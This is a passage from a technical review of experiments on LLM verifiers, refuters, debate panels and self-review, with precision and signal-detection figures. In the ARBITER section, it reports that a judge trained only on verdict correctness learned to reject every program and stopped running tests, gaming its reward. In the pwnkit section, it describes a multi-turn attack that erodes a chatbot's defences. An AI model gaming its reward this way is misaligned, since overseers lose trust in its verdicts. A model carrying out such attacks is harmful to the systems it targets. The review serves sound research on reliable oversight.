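| Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, challenge compulsory | 42 of 158 | 27 of 40 | 68% | 27% | 79.8% → 89.9% |
| Sonnet 4.6 in both roles, one call, challenge compulsory | 52 of 156 | 22 of 42 | 52% | 33% | 78.8% → 83.9% |
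| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini | 71 of 154 | 42 of 44 | 95% | 46% | 77.8% → 97.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Flash-Lite | 78 of 187 | 8 of 11 | 73% | 42% | 94.4% → 97.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5-pro, up to six attempts | 40 of 184 | 10 of 14 | 71% | 22% | 92.9% → 97.3% |

The compulsory challenge raised both *k* and *f* for Sonnet and Haiku. The signal-detection formulas give a rise in *d′* from 0.95 to 1.08, which is far too small to distinguish from chance with so few wrong answers, and a fall in *c* from 0.53 to 0.09. Most of the increase in *k* and *f* therefore seems to come from added strictness.

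The wording of the prompt makes this result unsurprising. Besides adding a required question, the compulsory version told the verifier to challenge by default, distrust reasoning that merely sounded plausible, and accept only an airtight case. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of having to object from the effect of a higher standard. The two versions were also tested in separate runs, in which the prover gave different answers. If the versions were equally precise, a difference as large as the observed one (84.2% versus 89.9%) would still appear about one time in six.

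A second set of runs, in the paper's appendix, had the opposite result. The standard protocol gave 101 right and 7 wrong answers, a precision of 93.5%. A version labelled "min-1", apparently the one with at least one compulsory challenge, gave 92 right and 9 wrong, a precision of 91.1%. Chance could again explain the differences.

The standard protocol also gave different results in the two sets of runs, with 152 answers reported in one and 108 in the other. Chance can't plausibly explain that gap, so the set-up must have differed in some way that had a bigger effect than the compulsory challenge. With two models, there is therefore no reliable evidence that making the challenge compulsory improves precision.

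### When the model checks itself in one call

Requiring a challenge mattered much more when one model played both parts. In this version, Sonnet 4.6 wrote the prover's case and the verifier's response in a single reply. Without a required challenge, it always accepted its own answer, so *k* and *f* were both zero and the stage used computing time with no effect.

Requiring the model to challenge its own answers made it filter them, but poorly. It withheld 22 wrong answers and 52 right ones, raising precision by about five points. Haiku, used as a separate verifier with no obligation to challenge, also withheld 22 wrong answers but only 24 right ones. Adding a second model therefore helped more than forcing the first to object to its own answers.

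The best argument for making a challenge mandatory is that it prevents a model from approving its own work without scrutiny. But once every candidate draws an objection, drawing one is no longer evidence about a candidate's quality. The challenge's value then depends on whether the model can tell a good reply to the objection from a bad one, and Sonnet was evidently not very good at this when it had written the reply itself.

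A much simpler method, in which no model challenged an answer, did at least as well as the compulsory challenge. Sedoc and colleagues had Sonnet answer each question eight times and reported the answer only if all eight agreed. This gave 130 right and 12 wrong answers, compared with 116 and 13 for the compulsory version, but used eight calls per question instead of about six.

The two methods made partly different mistakes. The verifier had withheld eight of the 12 wrong answers on which Sonnet agreed with itself eight times. Requiring answers to pass both tests would have left 103 right answers and four wrong ones, a precision of 96.3%. It would have removed those eight errors, but also 27 more right answers. A team that already samples several answers could still want that trade if its false reports do a lot of harm.

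### Choosing the verifier

Changing the models had a larger effect than changing the rule. GPT-5.4-mini, the harshest verifier, let through only two of GPT-5.4's 44 wrong answers but withheld nearly half of the right ones.

Its chemistry results show that precision alone can be misleading. Every answer it accepted was right, and Sedoc and colleagues suggest that a small model can catch a wrong sign or a bad ratio in a derivation without knowing the solution. But it accepted only 15 of 93 answers and withheld 42 of the 57 right ones, an *f* of 74%. In physics, it withheld 23 of 82 right answers, or 28%. The share of right answers a refuter withholds can therefore vary widely by subject, even with the same model and prompt.

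With Gemini 3.1 Pro as the prover, both verifiers reached a precision of 97.3%. Flash-Lite withheld 78 right answers and eight wrong ones, while GPT-5.5-pro withheld 40 right answers and ten wrong ones. The improvement may not be due to the stronger verifier, because the GPT-5.5-pro pairing also had up to six attempts to get an answer accepted, which gave right answers more chances to pass. It used about 29 calls per question, compared with four for the Flash-Lite pairing.

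Sedoc and colleagues judge a verifier mainly by the gap in accuracy between the answers it accepts and those it doesn't. Flash-Lite's gap was only 6.6 points, largely because Gemini was right 94% of the time. A refuter has the same problem on a list that is 95% true. Sedoc and colleagues read the small gap as a sign that Flash-Lite rejected right and wrong answers at about the same rate, but the counts suggest it rejected wrong answers more often (73% against 42%), although there were only 11 of them.

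A verifier can also lower a report's precision. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of expert questions on many subjects, much harder than GPQA for these models. Sonnet 4.6 answered 20.1% of them correctly, but only 15.2% of the answers that Haiku accepted were right. The published rates imply that Haiku withheld about 67% of the wrong answers (*k*) and 77% of the right ones (*f*).

The researchers attribute this to Haiku objecting where it knew something about the subject and accepting what it couldn't assess at all, but they didn't test that explanation. The inversion itself is also uncertain. Even if the pair had attempted all 513 questions used for the strongest pair, the difference would fall just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

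Stronger models did better. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the prover and Sonnet 4.6 as the verifier, precision rose only from 40.0% to 41.4%. With GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, it rose from 45.6% to 59.0%. Even with this second pair, the filter appeared to lower precision on engineering questions, though there were only 25. A refuter that works well on easy candidates may therefore fail on the difficult ones, where a team most wants a check.

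### Five specialists against one judge

Debate can make judges less likely to accept wrong answers and less likely to reject right ones at the same time. It did both in a side study in *VeRA* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a paper about producing fresh maths problems for benchmarks. The study used 195 proposed answers to 58 hard competition problems. Each problem had one right answer and two or three wrong ones, so about 30% of the proposed answers were right.

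The single judge was GPT-5.2 at low reasoning effort. The debate used five copies of the same model at the same setting, each with a different job:

- checking the algebra and formal consistency
- checking that the theorems used really apply
- solving the problem independently
- checking boundary cases and claims that something is the largest or smallest possible
- checking the result with numerical or symbolic calculations

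Each copy had to restate the claim, list ways it could be wrong, run its own check and consider the best opposing argument. In each of up to five rounds, the copies saw the current vote and the unresolved disagreements, and each had to answer an opposing claim and run a new, concrete check. An answer passed only if at least three of the five copies found positive support for it. The results are averages over three runs.

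| | Wrong answers accepted (of 137) | Right answers rejected (of 58) | *k* | *f* | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single judge | 24.7 | 27.7 | 82% | 48% | 55.1% |
| Debate | 3.0 | 21.0 | 98% | 36% | 92.5% |

*d′* rose from about 1.0 to 2.4, so this system distinguished right answers from wrong ones better. The results were consistent across runs, with the debate accepting two to four wrong answers each time and the single judge accepting 23 to 26.

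In another test in the same paper, on a different task, a judge gave five verdicts on each new problem, and the problem passed if at least four were correct. Making the rule stricter, with no other change, by requiring all five would have removed the only false acceptance among 50 test items but raised false rejections from three to 14.

The debate used up to 25 calls per candidate, compared with one for the single judge, and Cheng and colleagues attribute its gain to the exchange and the extra computation together. They didn't compare it with 25 independent verdicts, five specialists who never spoke to each other, or one judge allowed to reason for longer. Any of these might have produced much of the same gain. The result supports using more computation for verification, but it can't show that debate is the best way to use it.

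One plausible reason this debate went better than those of Wynn and colleagues is that the specialists had to do new work before every vote. A copy that changed its vote could therefore base the change on that work, not just on pressure from the other copies. The models in the earlier debates had only each other's reasoning and a request to update.

Even so, the debate rejected more than a third of the right answers. Its voting form separated "refuted" from "not sufficiently supported", so doubt didn't count as disproof. But an answer still needed three supporting votes, so one that nobody could confirm failed anyway. Cheng and colleagues found that some of the rejected right answers had solutions very hard to check, some drew mathematically wrong objections, and others had mixed evidence. A stage that rejected only refuted answers and labelled the unconfirmed ones could have kept some of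 these right answers, but it would probably have let more wrong ones through too.

### The challenger in a medical panel

The best-known system with a built-in devil's advocate is probably Microsoft's MAI-DxO, which diagnoses patients in simulated cases. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), a single model plays a panel of five doctors. Dr. Hypothesis keeps a ranked list of possible diagnoses. Dr. Test-Chooser picks tests that would separate them, Dr. Stewardship objects to wasteful tests, and Dr. Checklist looks for inconsistencies. Dr. Challenger has to point out contrary evidence, notice when the panel is sticking too closely to its first idea, and suggest tests that could prove the leading diagnosis wrong.

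In one published case, a 63-year-old woman had breathlessness, swelling and thickened tissue around her kidneys and major blood vessels. The panel's leading diagnosis was IgG4-related disease, an immune disorder. Dr. Challenger said that signs of disease in the bones could point to Erdheim-Chester disease, a rare blood disorder, but agreed that a cheap blood test should come first. After the blood test came back normal, the panel moved Erdheim-Chester to the top of its list and ordered a biopsy and X-rays of the leg bones.

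Dr. Challenger influences which evidence the panel collects next. The panel then decides together, and Dr. Challenger can't veto a diagnosis. The role therefore differs from a refuter at the end of a pipeline.

On 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, OpenAI's o3 was right 78.6% of the time with a minimal prompt and 81.9% when run as the panel. The gain in accuracy was not statistically significant, but the average cost of tests fell from $7,850 to $4,735. Most of the other models became significantly more accurate when run as panels.

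These results don't show how much the challenger contributed, because Nori and colleagues never ran the panel without Dr. Challenger. The five versions they tested differed only in the information available, the budget and the number of panels. They credit the role based on their own reading of cases, in which the panel often looked for contrary evidence and changed direction while o3 alone kept to its first impression. In the case they describe at most length, that of a patient who had drunk hand sanitiser in hospital, the decisive suggestion came from Dr. Hypothesis.

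Every patient was seriously ill, so the researchers also couldn't measure how often the system would diagnose a disease in a healthy person, or how often a challenger would prevent such false alarms. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*, later reported that the system was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. That result compares the whole system with doctors, so it doesn't isolate Dr. Challenger's contribution either.

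*Thinking Like a Clinician* (2026) tests a different diagnostic pipeline with and without its adversarial step, a final "Angel-Devil" debate similar to the prosecutor-and-defence design. The test used GPT-4.1-mini on 1,000 heart-disease cases. The main diagnosis was right in 86.7% of cases without the debate and 86.3% with it, or four fewer correct diagnoses. With the debate, two scores for how closely the text matched the reference diagnoses rose by 1.4 and about 3 points. The debate seems to have made the written diagnoses somewhat fuller without making the main one any more reliable.

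## Experiments on the refuter's independence

In most of these debates and panels, the opponent was the same model as the proposer with different instructions. Opposed roles may not add much independence. In *Beyond Self-Critique*, Eze (2026) had one model, DeepSeek-R1-32B, argue for research claims, argue against them and arbitrate. The two sides diverged more than in a debate with identical prompts. But an automatic check flagged 21.7% of the supporting citations as ungrounded, compared with 25.9% for plain self-critique, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.61).

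A pipeline can make the refuter more independent by running it in a fresh session, without the reasoning behind the finding, or by using a different model.

### The same error as one's own and as someone else's

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested whether models treat an error differently when it appears to be their own. Suppose the question is "What is 1 + 1?" and the wrong answer is 3. In one version, the wrong answer stands at the start of the model's own reply, and the model continues from there. In the other, the user's message contains both the question and the wrong answer, and the model replies to it. The text of the error is identical. The score is the share of cases in which the model ends up with the right answer, and the *self-correction blind spot* is

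blind spot = 1 − (score after its own error) / (score after the user's error)

A model that recovers from 80% of the user's errors but only 20% of its own would have a blind spot of 75%.

The errors came from 286 trivial questions, 1,313 school maths solutions with an inserted mistake, and 448 harder solutions in which a model had made a genuine mistake. Fourteen open models without built-in reasoning had an average blind spot of 64.5%, compared with 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger model from 2025.

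Tsui traces the effect to training data. In five collections of model answers used for training, the typical example contained no correction words such as "wait" or "however". In two collections written by reasoning models, the typical example contained 30 and 170 of them. Training Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples from one of the reasoning-model collections reduced its blind spot by 76%. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the models' blind spot by 89% on average, without additional training. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot, so the 64.5% figure is a poor guide to the strongest models of late 2026.

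It's also a poor guide to how much a fresh session would help. Most of the errors were planted, and a model often knows enough to correct those. When Tsui took mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as a user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. They might have caught more if asked to look for errors, but neither version of the test asked them to.

*The Self-Correction Illusion* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models name an error more often when it also appears outside their own reasoning. The researchers inserted a wrong claim into a model's reasoning on a maths or logic task, then told the model to audit its reasoning and name any error. In the comparison conditions, an exact copy of the claim also appeared, labelled as a user's message, a tool's output or a stored memory. They ran 12 combinations of model and task, with 30 tasks each.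 Llama 3.3 70B never named the maths error when it was only in its own reasoning, but did so in 26 of 30 tasks when the copy was in memory. Claude Sonnet 4's rate rose from 53% to 93%. In ten of the 12 combinations, at least one outside label clearly raised the rate, by 23 to 93 percentage points. Repeating the claim inside the model's own reasoning barely helped, so a second copy alone doesn't explain the gain.

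The models' final answers hardly changed, because the models had often worked out the right result without mentioning that the earlier claim was wrong. This is harmless when only the answer matters, but a refuter has to judge the claim itself, so correcting an error without mentioning it would leave a false finding in the report.

The benefit also depended on how the prompt described the outside material. When Qwen2.5-72B was told to treat the memory as truth and not verify it, it adopted 70% of false claims, up from 3.3%. A pipeline that presents its candidates as established facts could lose much of the benefit of moving them to a fresh session.

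### Same session or fresh session

Both experiments used only wrong claims, so they can't show whether models also reject more correct claims when the claims come from outside the model. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) included both kinds. Models wrote code patches for real software issues and rated how likely each patch was to be correct. The projects' own tests then determined which patches worked.

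The ratings separated working patches from broken ones best in a new session, where the patch arrived in a user's message. A randomly chosen working patch then had a 99% chance of being rated higher than a randomly chosen broken one. That chance was 92% when the model rated its patch in a follow-up turn and 89% when it wrote and rated the patch in one reply. If the ratings of working and broken patches follow two bell curves with equal spread, a refuter that drops 10% of working patches would catch about 98% of broken ones in a new session, 76% in a follow-up turn and 67% in the same reply.

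The models overrated their broken patches more than their working ones, so a stricter cut-off would not have restored the lost ability to tell them apart. The effect was much weaker when another model had written the patch. Telling a model in a new session that it had written the patch made little difference, so the problem seems to come from where the work appears in the conversation. Giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason didn't consistently help in a related test on insecure code. Reasoning models may therefore still overrate their own work, even though they recover well from the errors Tsui planted.

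Results are less clear when the reviewer has to search a whole document for errors. In *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 produced ten Python programs, ten tutorials and ten presentation scripts in Korean, with five planted errors in each. The same model then reviewed each document three times under each of four conditions, for a total of 360 reviews. F1 combines the other two percentages in the table.

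| Review | Planted errors found | Reports matching a planted error | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session, document only | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% |
| Fresh session, with the original request | 21.8% | 27.4% | 23.8% |
| Same session, one review | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1% |
| Same session, second review | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7% |

In the original paper, from March 2026, the fresh session with only the document beat all three alternatives, with medium to large effects (Cohen's d of 0.52 to 0.72). Those comparisons used only the first run, in which the fresh session scored an F1 of 37.2%, compared with 25.0% and 23.7% in the other two runs.

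A later audit weakened the result further. It found that in one same-session run, 92% of the error descriptions appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files, so the model may not have produced them. Song excluded that run and revised the paper. Across the remaining runs, the fresh session still did significantly better than a second review in the same session (p = 0.004), but not significantly better than a single same-session review (p = 0.26). The remaining difference is also confounded by language, because the fresh sessions answered in English and the same-session reviews in Korean.

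The scoring also makes the absolute figures hard to interpret. A program compared each report with the planted errors and counted every unmatched report as false, including any that identified a real defect Claude had introduced by accident. A report could also count as correct if it named the right line but described the wrong problem.

The evidence for using a fresh session therefore comes mainly from Khullar and colleagues' ratings. Their task is also closer to refutation, because the model judged one specific piece of work instead of searching for anything that might be wrong.

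### Extra review rounds

In *More Rounds, More Noise*, Song (2026) used the same 30 documents to test whether a second round helps when every review takes place in a fresh session. In the fullest version, the reviewer asked questions after its first review, a separate session answered as the author, and a new reviewer received the document and this exchange. Another version ran a second review with nothing carried over from the first. The table gives the average number of reports per document.

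| Procedure | Planted errors found | False reports | Duplicates | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One review | 2.64 | 5.23 | 1.43 | 0.376 |
| Second review with questions and answers | 3.03 | 8.47 | 3.70 | 0.303 |
| Second review with no information from the first | 3.10 | 9.70 | 5.60 | 0.263 |

The question-and-answer round found 15% more planted errors but produced 62% more false reports. It lowered F1 (Cohen's d = −0.59), and the uninformed second review lowered it more (d = −0.97). Precision fell from 30% to 20% with the question-and-answer round and to 17% with the second review, partly because the paper counts duplicates against precision. If duplicates are ignored, precision fell from about 34% to 26% and 24%, a smaller but still substantial decline.

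Song attributes this to "false positive pressure", meaning that a reviewer asked for more errors invents them once it has found the easy ones. But the worst result came from a second reviewer that saw no sign of an earlier review. A simpler explanation is that merging two reviewers' lists keeps the false reports from both, while many of the true ones are duplicates. When Song kept only errors found by at least two of three separate reviews, F1 rose slightly, to 0.393.

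In a refutation stage, letting every objection from every round count would amount to the any-kill rule.

Conversation with the author also led some reviewers in a pilot to criticise the author's answers instead of the document. A new prompt with an instruction not to do this only reduced false reports from 11.4 to 10.5 per document.

These scores aren't comparable with those in the earlier paper. A single fresh review found 27% of the planted errors there and 53% here, a difference Song attributes to a new matching program.

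### A different model with similar mistakes

A refuter from another developer helps only if it catches mistakes that the finding model misses. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions to measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
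|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Two models from the same company agreed more often than otherwise similar pairs, by about two percentage points on Helm and seven on HuggingFace. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes. The published regression for Helm implies that two models of average accuracy from different companies give the same wrong answer on about 60% of the questions they both get wrong, rising to about 74% if each model is one standard deviation more accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) separately found that errors become more similar as capability rises.

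Suppose a refuter answers each question itself, kills the candidate if the answers differ, and is wrong on half of the questions that the finding model got wrong. If its wrong answers were random picks from three options, it would repeat the finding model's error one time in six, so *k* would be 83%. If its wrong answers matched the finding model's 60% of the time, *k* would be 70%, and at 74% it would be 63%. A stronger refuter would be wrong less often, which would raise *k*, but its remaining mistakes would be more likely to match those of a strong finding model.

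The correlation that Han's calculations assume is therefore real, and choosing a refuter from another company removes only part of it. Several refuters can still endorse the same false finding, as happened in Agarwal's campaign on the encryption library OpenSSL. But the multiple-choice figures don't apply directly to bug reports, because there are many more ways to be wrong about a codebase than about a question with four options.

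*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) adds reviewers from two other developers to the earlier experiment, which makes it more like a pipeline. GPT-5.4, given only the document, scored an F1 of 32.1%, not significantly higher than the 28.6% for Claude in a fresh session. The cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 27.0%, so a different model is not automatically a better reviewer.

The advantage appeared when two reviews were combined. A review by Claude and a review by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 planted errors, while two reviews by Claude found 64 (p = 0.006). If the two models had missed errors independently, they would have found about 96. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair (52% versus 57% on the documents where the comparison was possible), so some of the gain may come from GPT-5.4 being a stronger reviewer. These counts also exclude the false reports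 that a second reviewer adds.

Changing the model affected which errors the reviewer found more than changing the session did. When Claude reviewed once in the same session and once in a fresh one, 60% of the errors found by either review were found by both. This overlap was 52% between two fresh Claude reviews, 46% between Claude and GPT-5.4, and 37% between Claude and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Part of the difference may come from the models finding different numbers of errors.

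Other evidence suggests that models judge their own mistakes more leniently even when they aren't continuing the same reply. In *RiddleBench* (2025), a benchmark of logic puzzles, QwQ 32B identified 17.3% of its own flawed solutions as flawed but 44.1% of another model's. The two sets of solutions were different, so the other model's mistakes may have been easier to spot. Still, the result is consistent with the leniency in the study of medical images.

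An outside refuter may also reject true findings because of gaps in its own knowledge. Song classified 187 of the 1,995 false reports from the other developers' models as errors of this kind. In 136 of them, the reviewer reported that a real feature or tool didn't exist. The classification relied on unvalidated keywords, but a refuter could clearly make this mistake about a library released after its training.

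### Separate calls in a proof system

The developers of QED, an open-source system that writes proofs for research problems in mathematics, encountered both kinds of dependence. *QED* (An, Ye et al., 2026) reports that a model that wrote and checked a proof in one session tended to accept its own flawed arguments. The developers had already tried separate calls to the same model, which kept the proof's history out of the check, but the verifier still often missed subtle flaws in proofs that the same model had written.

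An and colleagues observed this during development, not in a controlled test. They give no error counts for the early versions, and they changed several other parts of the system before the final evaluation.

The final results complicate their diagnosis. GPT-5.5 wrote 214 proof candidates, and a verifier using the same model accepted 17, all of which human experts also accepted. By then the verifier worked in stages, checking matters such as the exact problem statement and the citations before examining each logical step. A verifier can therefore be reliable without using a different model, though with only 17 accepted proofs, the true error rate among them could be as high as about 16%. The number of correct proofs among the 197 rejected candidates is unknown, so this result can't be used to estimate *f*.

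### The cost of hiding context

Hiding the finder's reasoning can help a refuter keep true findings as well as reject false ones, since the restaurant auditors rejected more good recommendations when given detailed accounts. But a refuter that doesn't know the conditions under which a bug appears may be unable to reproduce it.

The project behind the security scanner pwnkit accepts this risk; its stated policy is that missing a real finding is better than confirming a false one. According to pwnkit's *Blind Verification*, the verifier receives the original attack message, the target's response and the target's location, but none of the attacker's reasoning. It sends the attack again and discards the finding if the attack fails. The project estimates that this removes 30–60% of raw findings, but gives no results on labelled findings.

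One of its examples is an attack on a chatbot that works only after eight earlier messages have weakened the target's defences. The verifier sends the last message alone, the attack fails, and pwnkit classifies the finding as a false positive. But a real attacker could send all nine messages, so the vulnerability may well be genuine. Also, the verifier's instructions include only the first 500 characters of the original attack message, which may not be enough to repeat a longer one.

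Withholding the requirements did little harm in Song's experiment. It changed F1 by −0.2 points for GPT-5.4, +2.2 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and +3.0 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but Song did not report a significance test. A reviewer could also find many of the planted errors from the document alone, whereas a bug that depends on earlier messages, a configuration setting or a particular file can fail to appear without them. In pwnkit's example, the verifier could receive all nine messages in order without the attacker's explanation of why they work.

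## Experiments in which a refutation needs evidence

A refuter in a fresh session, or one from another company, can still raise a false objection. In most of the experiments described so far, an objection alone was enough to reject a candidate. A pipeline can instead check each objection before acting on it, either by asking a model about that one objection or by running a test, such as giving a program an input that should make it fail.

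A single counterexample refutes the claim that a program is correct or that a theorem holds, because these are claims about every case. A bug report claims only that some harmful input exists. One such input proves the report true, but proving it false requires ruling out every possible input. Most of the experiments below use claims about every case, which gives their refuters an advantage over refuters of bug reports.

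### Checking each alleged error

OSVerify, the system that Nie and colleagues built to remove more invalid solutions under a fixed cap on lost valid ones, rests on a guess about difficulty: checking a named error should be easier than finding it. It works as follows:

1. A model splits a solution into two consecutive parts and splits each part again, unless a part is already too small. With the whole solution, this gives up to seven overlapping pieces.
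2. A *proposer* looks for errors in each piece, with the problem and the full solution in view. It must point to a specific step and explain why the error would matter. Its prompt tells it to lean towards reporting serious gaps, since a later check will follow.
3. A *validator* receives the problem, the full solution and one alleged error. It decides whether the error is unreal, real but minor, or substantial, meaning that it invalidates the solution. It does this 16 times for each alleged error.
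4. The solution's score is the largest share of "substantial" votes that any single alleged error received. OSVerify rejects the solution if the score reaches a chosen threshold.

If three alleged errors receive 2, 5 and 15 of their 16 votes, the score is 15/16. Several weak objections therefore never add up to a rejection, whereas under the any-kill rule each of them could cause one.

To test the guess, the researchers ran gpt-oss-120b, which they chose as a deliberately weak model, on 94 solutions to research-level maths problems. They used AUROC (the area under the ROC curve) to measure how well its rejection scores ranked bad items above good ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. AUROC was 0.68 when the model judged whole solutions and 0.90 when it judged individual alleged errors.

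One of the two figures describes solutions labelled by people, and the other describes alleged errors labelled by GPT-6 Astra. The 0.90 also ignores any error that the proposer missed, because the validator never receives it. A better test is the share of invalid solutions that the whole system rejects. The next table gives that share when the system may reject at most 5% of the valid solutions, again with gpt-oss-120b. "Voting" means 16 verdicts on the whole solution, with the best cut-off.

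| Set of solutions | Voting | OSVerify | OSVerify with trained validator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam100 | 38.4% | 70.4% | 89.6% |
| Hard2Verify | 69.2% | 84.7% | 83.2% |
| FirstProof-Eval (research level) | 35.9% | 58.0% | 62.3% |

Putnam100 contains 50 official solutions to problems from the Putnam, an American university competition, and 58 wrong solutions written by models. On a list of 100 candidates, 30 of them true, its three rejection rates would give a precision of about 40%, 58% and 80%, and would wrongly reject one or two true findings.

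Extra computation doesn't explain OSVerify's advantage over voting. When Nie and colleagues gave each method about 128,000 tokens per solution, OSVerify rejected 86.2% of the invalid Putnam100 solutions, while voting on whole solutions rejected 41.4%. Raising the number of votes from 16 to 64 lowered voting's rejection rate from 41.4% to 39.7%.

The trained validator learned from 1,687 alleged errors and earned a reward whenever its verdict matched the label. Training helped greatly on Putnam100, a little on the research problems and not at all on Hard2Verify, where the untrained validator was already confirming nearly everything the proposer found. Some of the Putnam100 gain may be spurious, because the validator could have learned to recognise the style of official solutions. Putnam100's valid solutions are official and its invalid ones come from models, and much of the training data also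 came from the Putnam.

All these figures use thresholds chosen on the test solutions. In a more realistic check, the researchers chose the threshold on 100 other valid Putnam solutions. The untrained OSVerify then rejected a solution only if all 16 votes confirmed an error. It rejected 45 of the 58 invalid solutions and two of the 50 valid ones. Voting rejected nothing, because at least two of the 100 valid solutions had received 16 negative verdicts out of 16, so no threshold was strict enough.

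Those two lost solutions show the weakness of this kind of evidence. All 16 verdicts agreed on a fatal error in an official solution, and the validator had no outside information to correct it.

An error can also be real without making the conclusion false. With stronger models, OSVerify found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI preprints it checked, each of which claimed to solve a central problem in its area of mathematics. Experts confirmed the mistakes, but the main results still held after correction. A self-refutation stage that rejected all 11 would have been right if the candidate finding was "this proof is correct as written", but would have deleted 11 true findings if it was "this theorem is true".

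### Can models build counterexamples?

For a program, a counterexample is a permitted input that makes the program give a wrong answer, crash or run too long. Anyone can check it by running the program, without trusting the refuter's reasoning.

In early 2025, models were very bad at producing counterexamples. *Can Language Models Falsify?* (Sinha, Goel and colleagues, 2025) introduced REFUTE, a benchmark of 324 subtly wrong programs from contests on the site Codeforces. The model had to write a short script that printed an input on which the program failed. The researchers left out programs that random inputs could break within a minute. Half of the remaining programs had passed at least 17 tests before failing.

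The best model, OpenAI's o3-mini at high effort, broke 8.9% of the programs, although its contest rating implied that it could solve about 48% of the problems itself. Letting it run code didn't help, and it broke only 9.3% even when it was given a correct solution.

Newer models do far better. *Beyond the Verdict* (Deng, Li and colleagues, October 2026) tested several of them on two collections. One comes from the Universal Online Judge (UOJ), a Chinese contest site, and includes 1,046 programs that passed all the standard tests before another user found an input that broke them. The other, USACO-Judge, contains 900 correct and faulty programs for problems from the 2026 USA Computing Olympiad. The table shows the share of faulty programs that each model broke. ARBITER is the researchers' own judge, trained from the Qwen model in the row above it.

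| Model | UOJ, failed standard tests | UOJ, passed standard tests | USACO-Judge, harder problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, no tools | 78.7% | 77.0% | 92.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, no tools | 77.0% | 67.1% | 87.6% |
| Qwen3.6-35B, with tools | 41.3% | 31.5% | 45.9% |
| ARBITER, with tools | 61.5% | 50.7% | 79.4% |

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had one attempt and couldn't run any code. The programs differ from those in REFUTE, so the rise from 9% to 77% doesn't measure progress exactly, but the UOJ programs that had passed every standard test were not easy to refute. Newer models have since replaced both, so the 2025 result is no longer a reason to doubt that a refuter can find counterexamples.

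### Rewarding a judge for breaking programs

ARBITER receives a problem and a program, but neither the official tests nor a correct solution. It can write and run its own tests. It then returns a verdict, an explanation and, for most rejections, a script that prints an input meant to make the program fail. A separate system checks whether the input is legal and whether the program fails on it.

Deng and colleagues first rewarded the judge only for correct verdicts. About 85% of the training programs were faulty, so rejecting everything was an easy way to score well. The judge's average number of tool calls fell from 4.9 per program to less than one. Its reward rose, but its accuracy on separate programs stayed between 56% and 58%.

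In the final scheme, most of the reward for rejecting a faulty program depends on evidence. A correct rejection alone receives 0.05. The judge gets another 0.05 if its script runs, 0.10 if the input is legal, 0.75 if the input breaks the program and 0.05 for naming the right type of failure. Accepting a correct program receives the full 1.00, since no single input could prove it correct. Training raised the Qwen model's counterexample success across both collections from 41% to 63% and its verdict accuracy on USACO-Judge from 71% to 87%, with the same tools before and after.

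The researchers also tested a penalty for accepting a faulty program. The next table compares two training runs at the same early point. The runs differed only in this penalty. The candidate is again the claim that a program is correct, and the counts are calculated from the published percentages.

| Problems | Penalty | Precision | Recall | Correct programs rejected | Faulty programs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
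| Easier | 0 | 97.6% | 88.9% | 10 of 90 | 2 of 180 |
| Easier | 0.5 | 100% | 83.3% | 15 of 90 | 0 of 180 |
| Harder | 0 | 77.8% | 76.7% | 49 of 210 | 46 of 420 |
| Harder | 0.5 | 81.0% | 62.9% | 78 of 210 | 31 of 420 |

On the harder problems, the penalty made the judge reject 15 more faulty programs and 29 more correct ones. That is worthwhile only if accepting a faulty program is at least about twice as bad as rejecting a correct one. Calculated with the signal-detection formulas, *d′* fell from about 1.95 to 1.78, so the penalty made the judge stricter but no better at telling faulty programs from correct ones. Deng and colleagues set the penalty to zero for the final ARBITER.

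Even a judge trained to produce evidence rejects many correct programs. On the harder USACO problems, the final ARBITER rejected 33% of correct programs and GPT-5.5 rejected about 20%. This can happen because a rejection counts even when the input provided with it fails to break the program.

A pipeline could ignore those unproven rejections and discard a candidate only when the input demonstrably breaks it. The table shows the estimated effect of both rules on 100 programs, 30 of them correct, based on the published figures and assuming that the input checker makes no mistakes.

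| Judge and rule | *k* | *f* | Correct programs kept | Faulty programs kept | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, verdict is enough | 96% | 20% | 24.1 | 2.7 | 90% |
| GPT-5.5, working counterexample needed | 92% | 0% | 30 | 5.6 | 84% |
| ARBITER, verdict is enough | 93% | 33% | 20.2 | 4.8 | 81% |
| ARBITER, working counterexample needed | 79% | 0% | 30 | 14.4 | 68% |

Precision falls when a refutation needs evidence, but no correct program is rejected. With GPT-5.5, the requirement keeps about six correct programs that would otherwise be rejected and lets through about three more faulty ones. Precision falls less with models that are better at finding counterexamples.

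Assuming a perfect checker is generous, because the checking system recognised wrong answers by comparing each program with a reference solution, which a team reviewing ordinary code doesn't have. Crashes and timeouts can be detected without one, but 65% to 77% of ARBITER's successful counterexamples, depending on the collection, made the program give a wrong answer.

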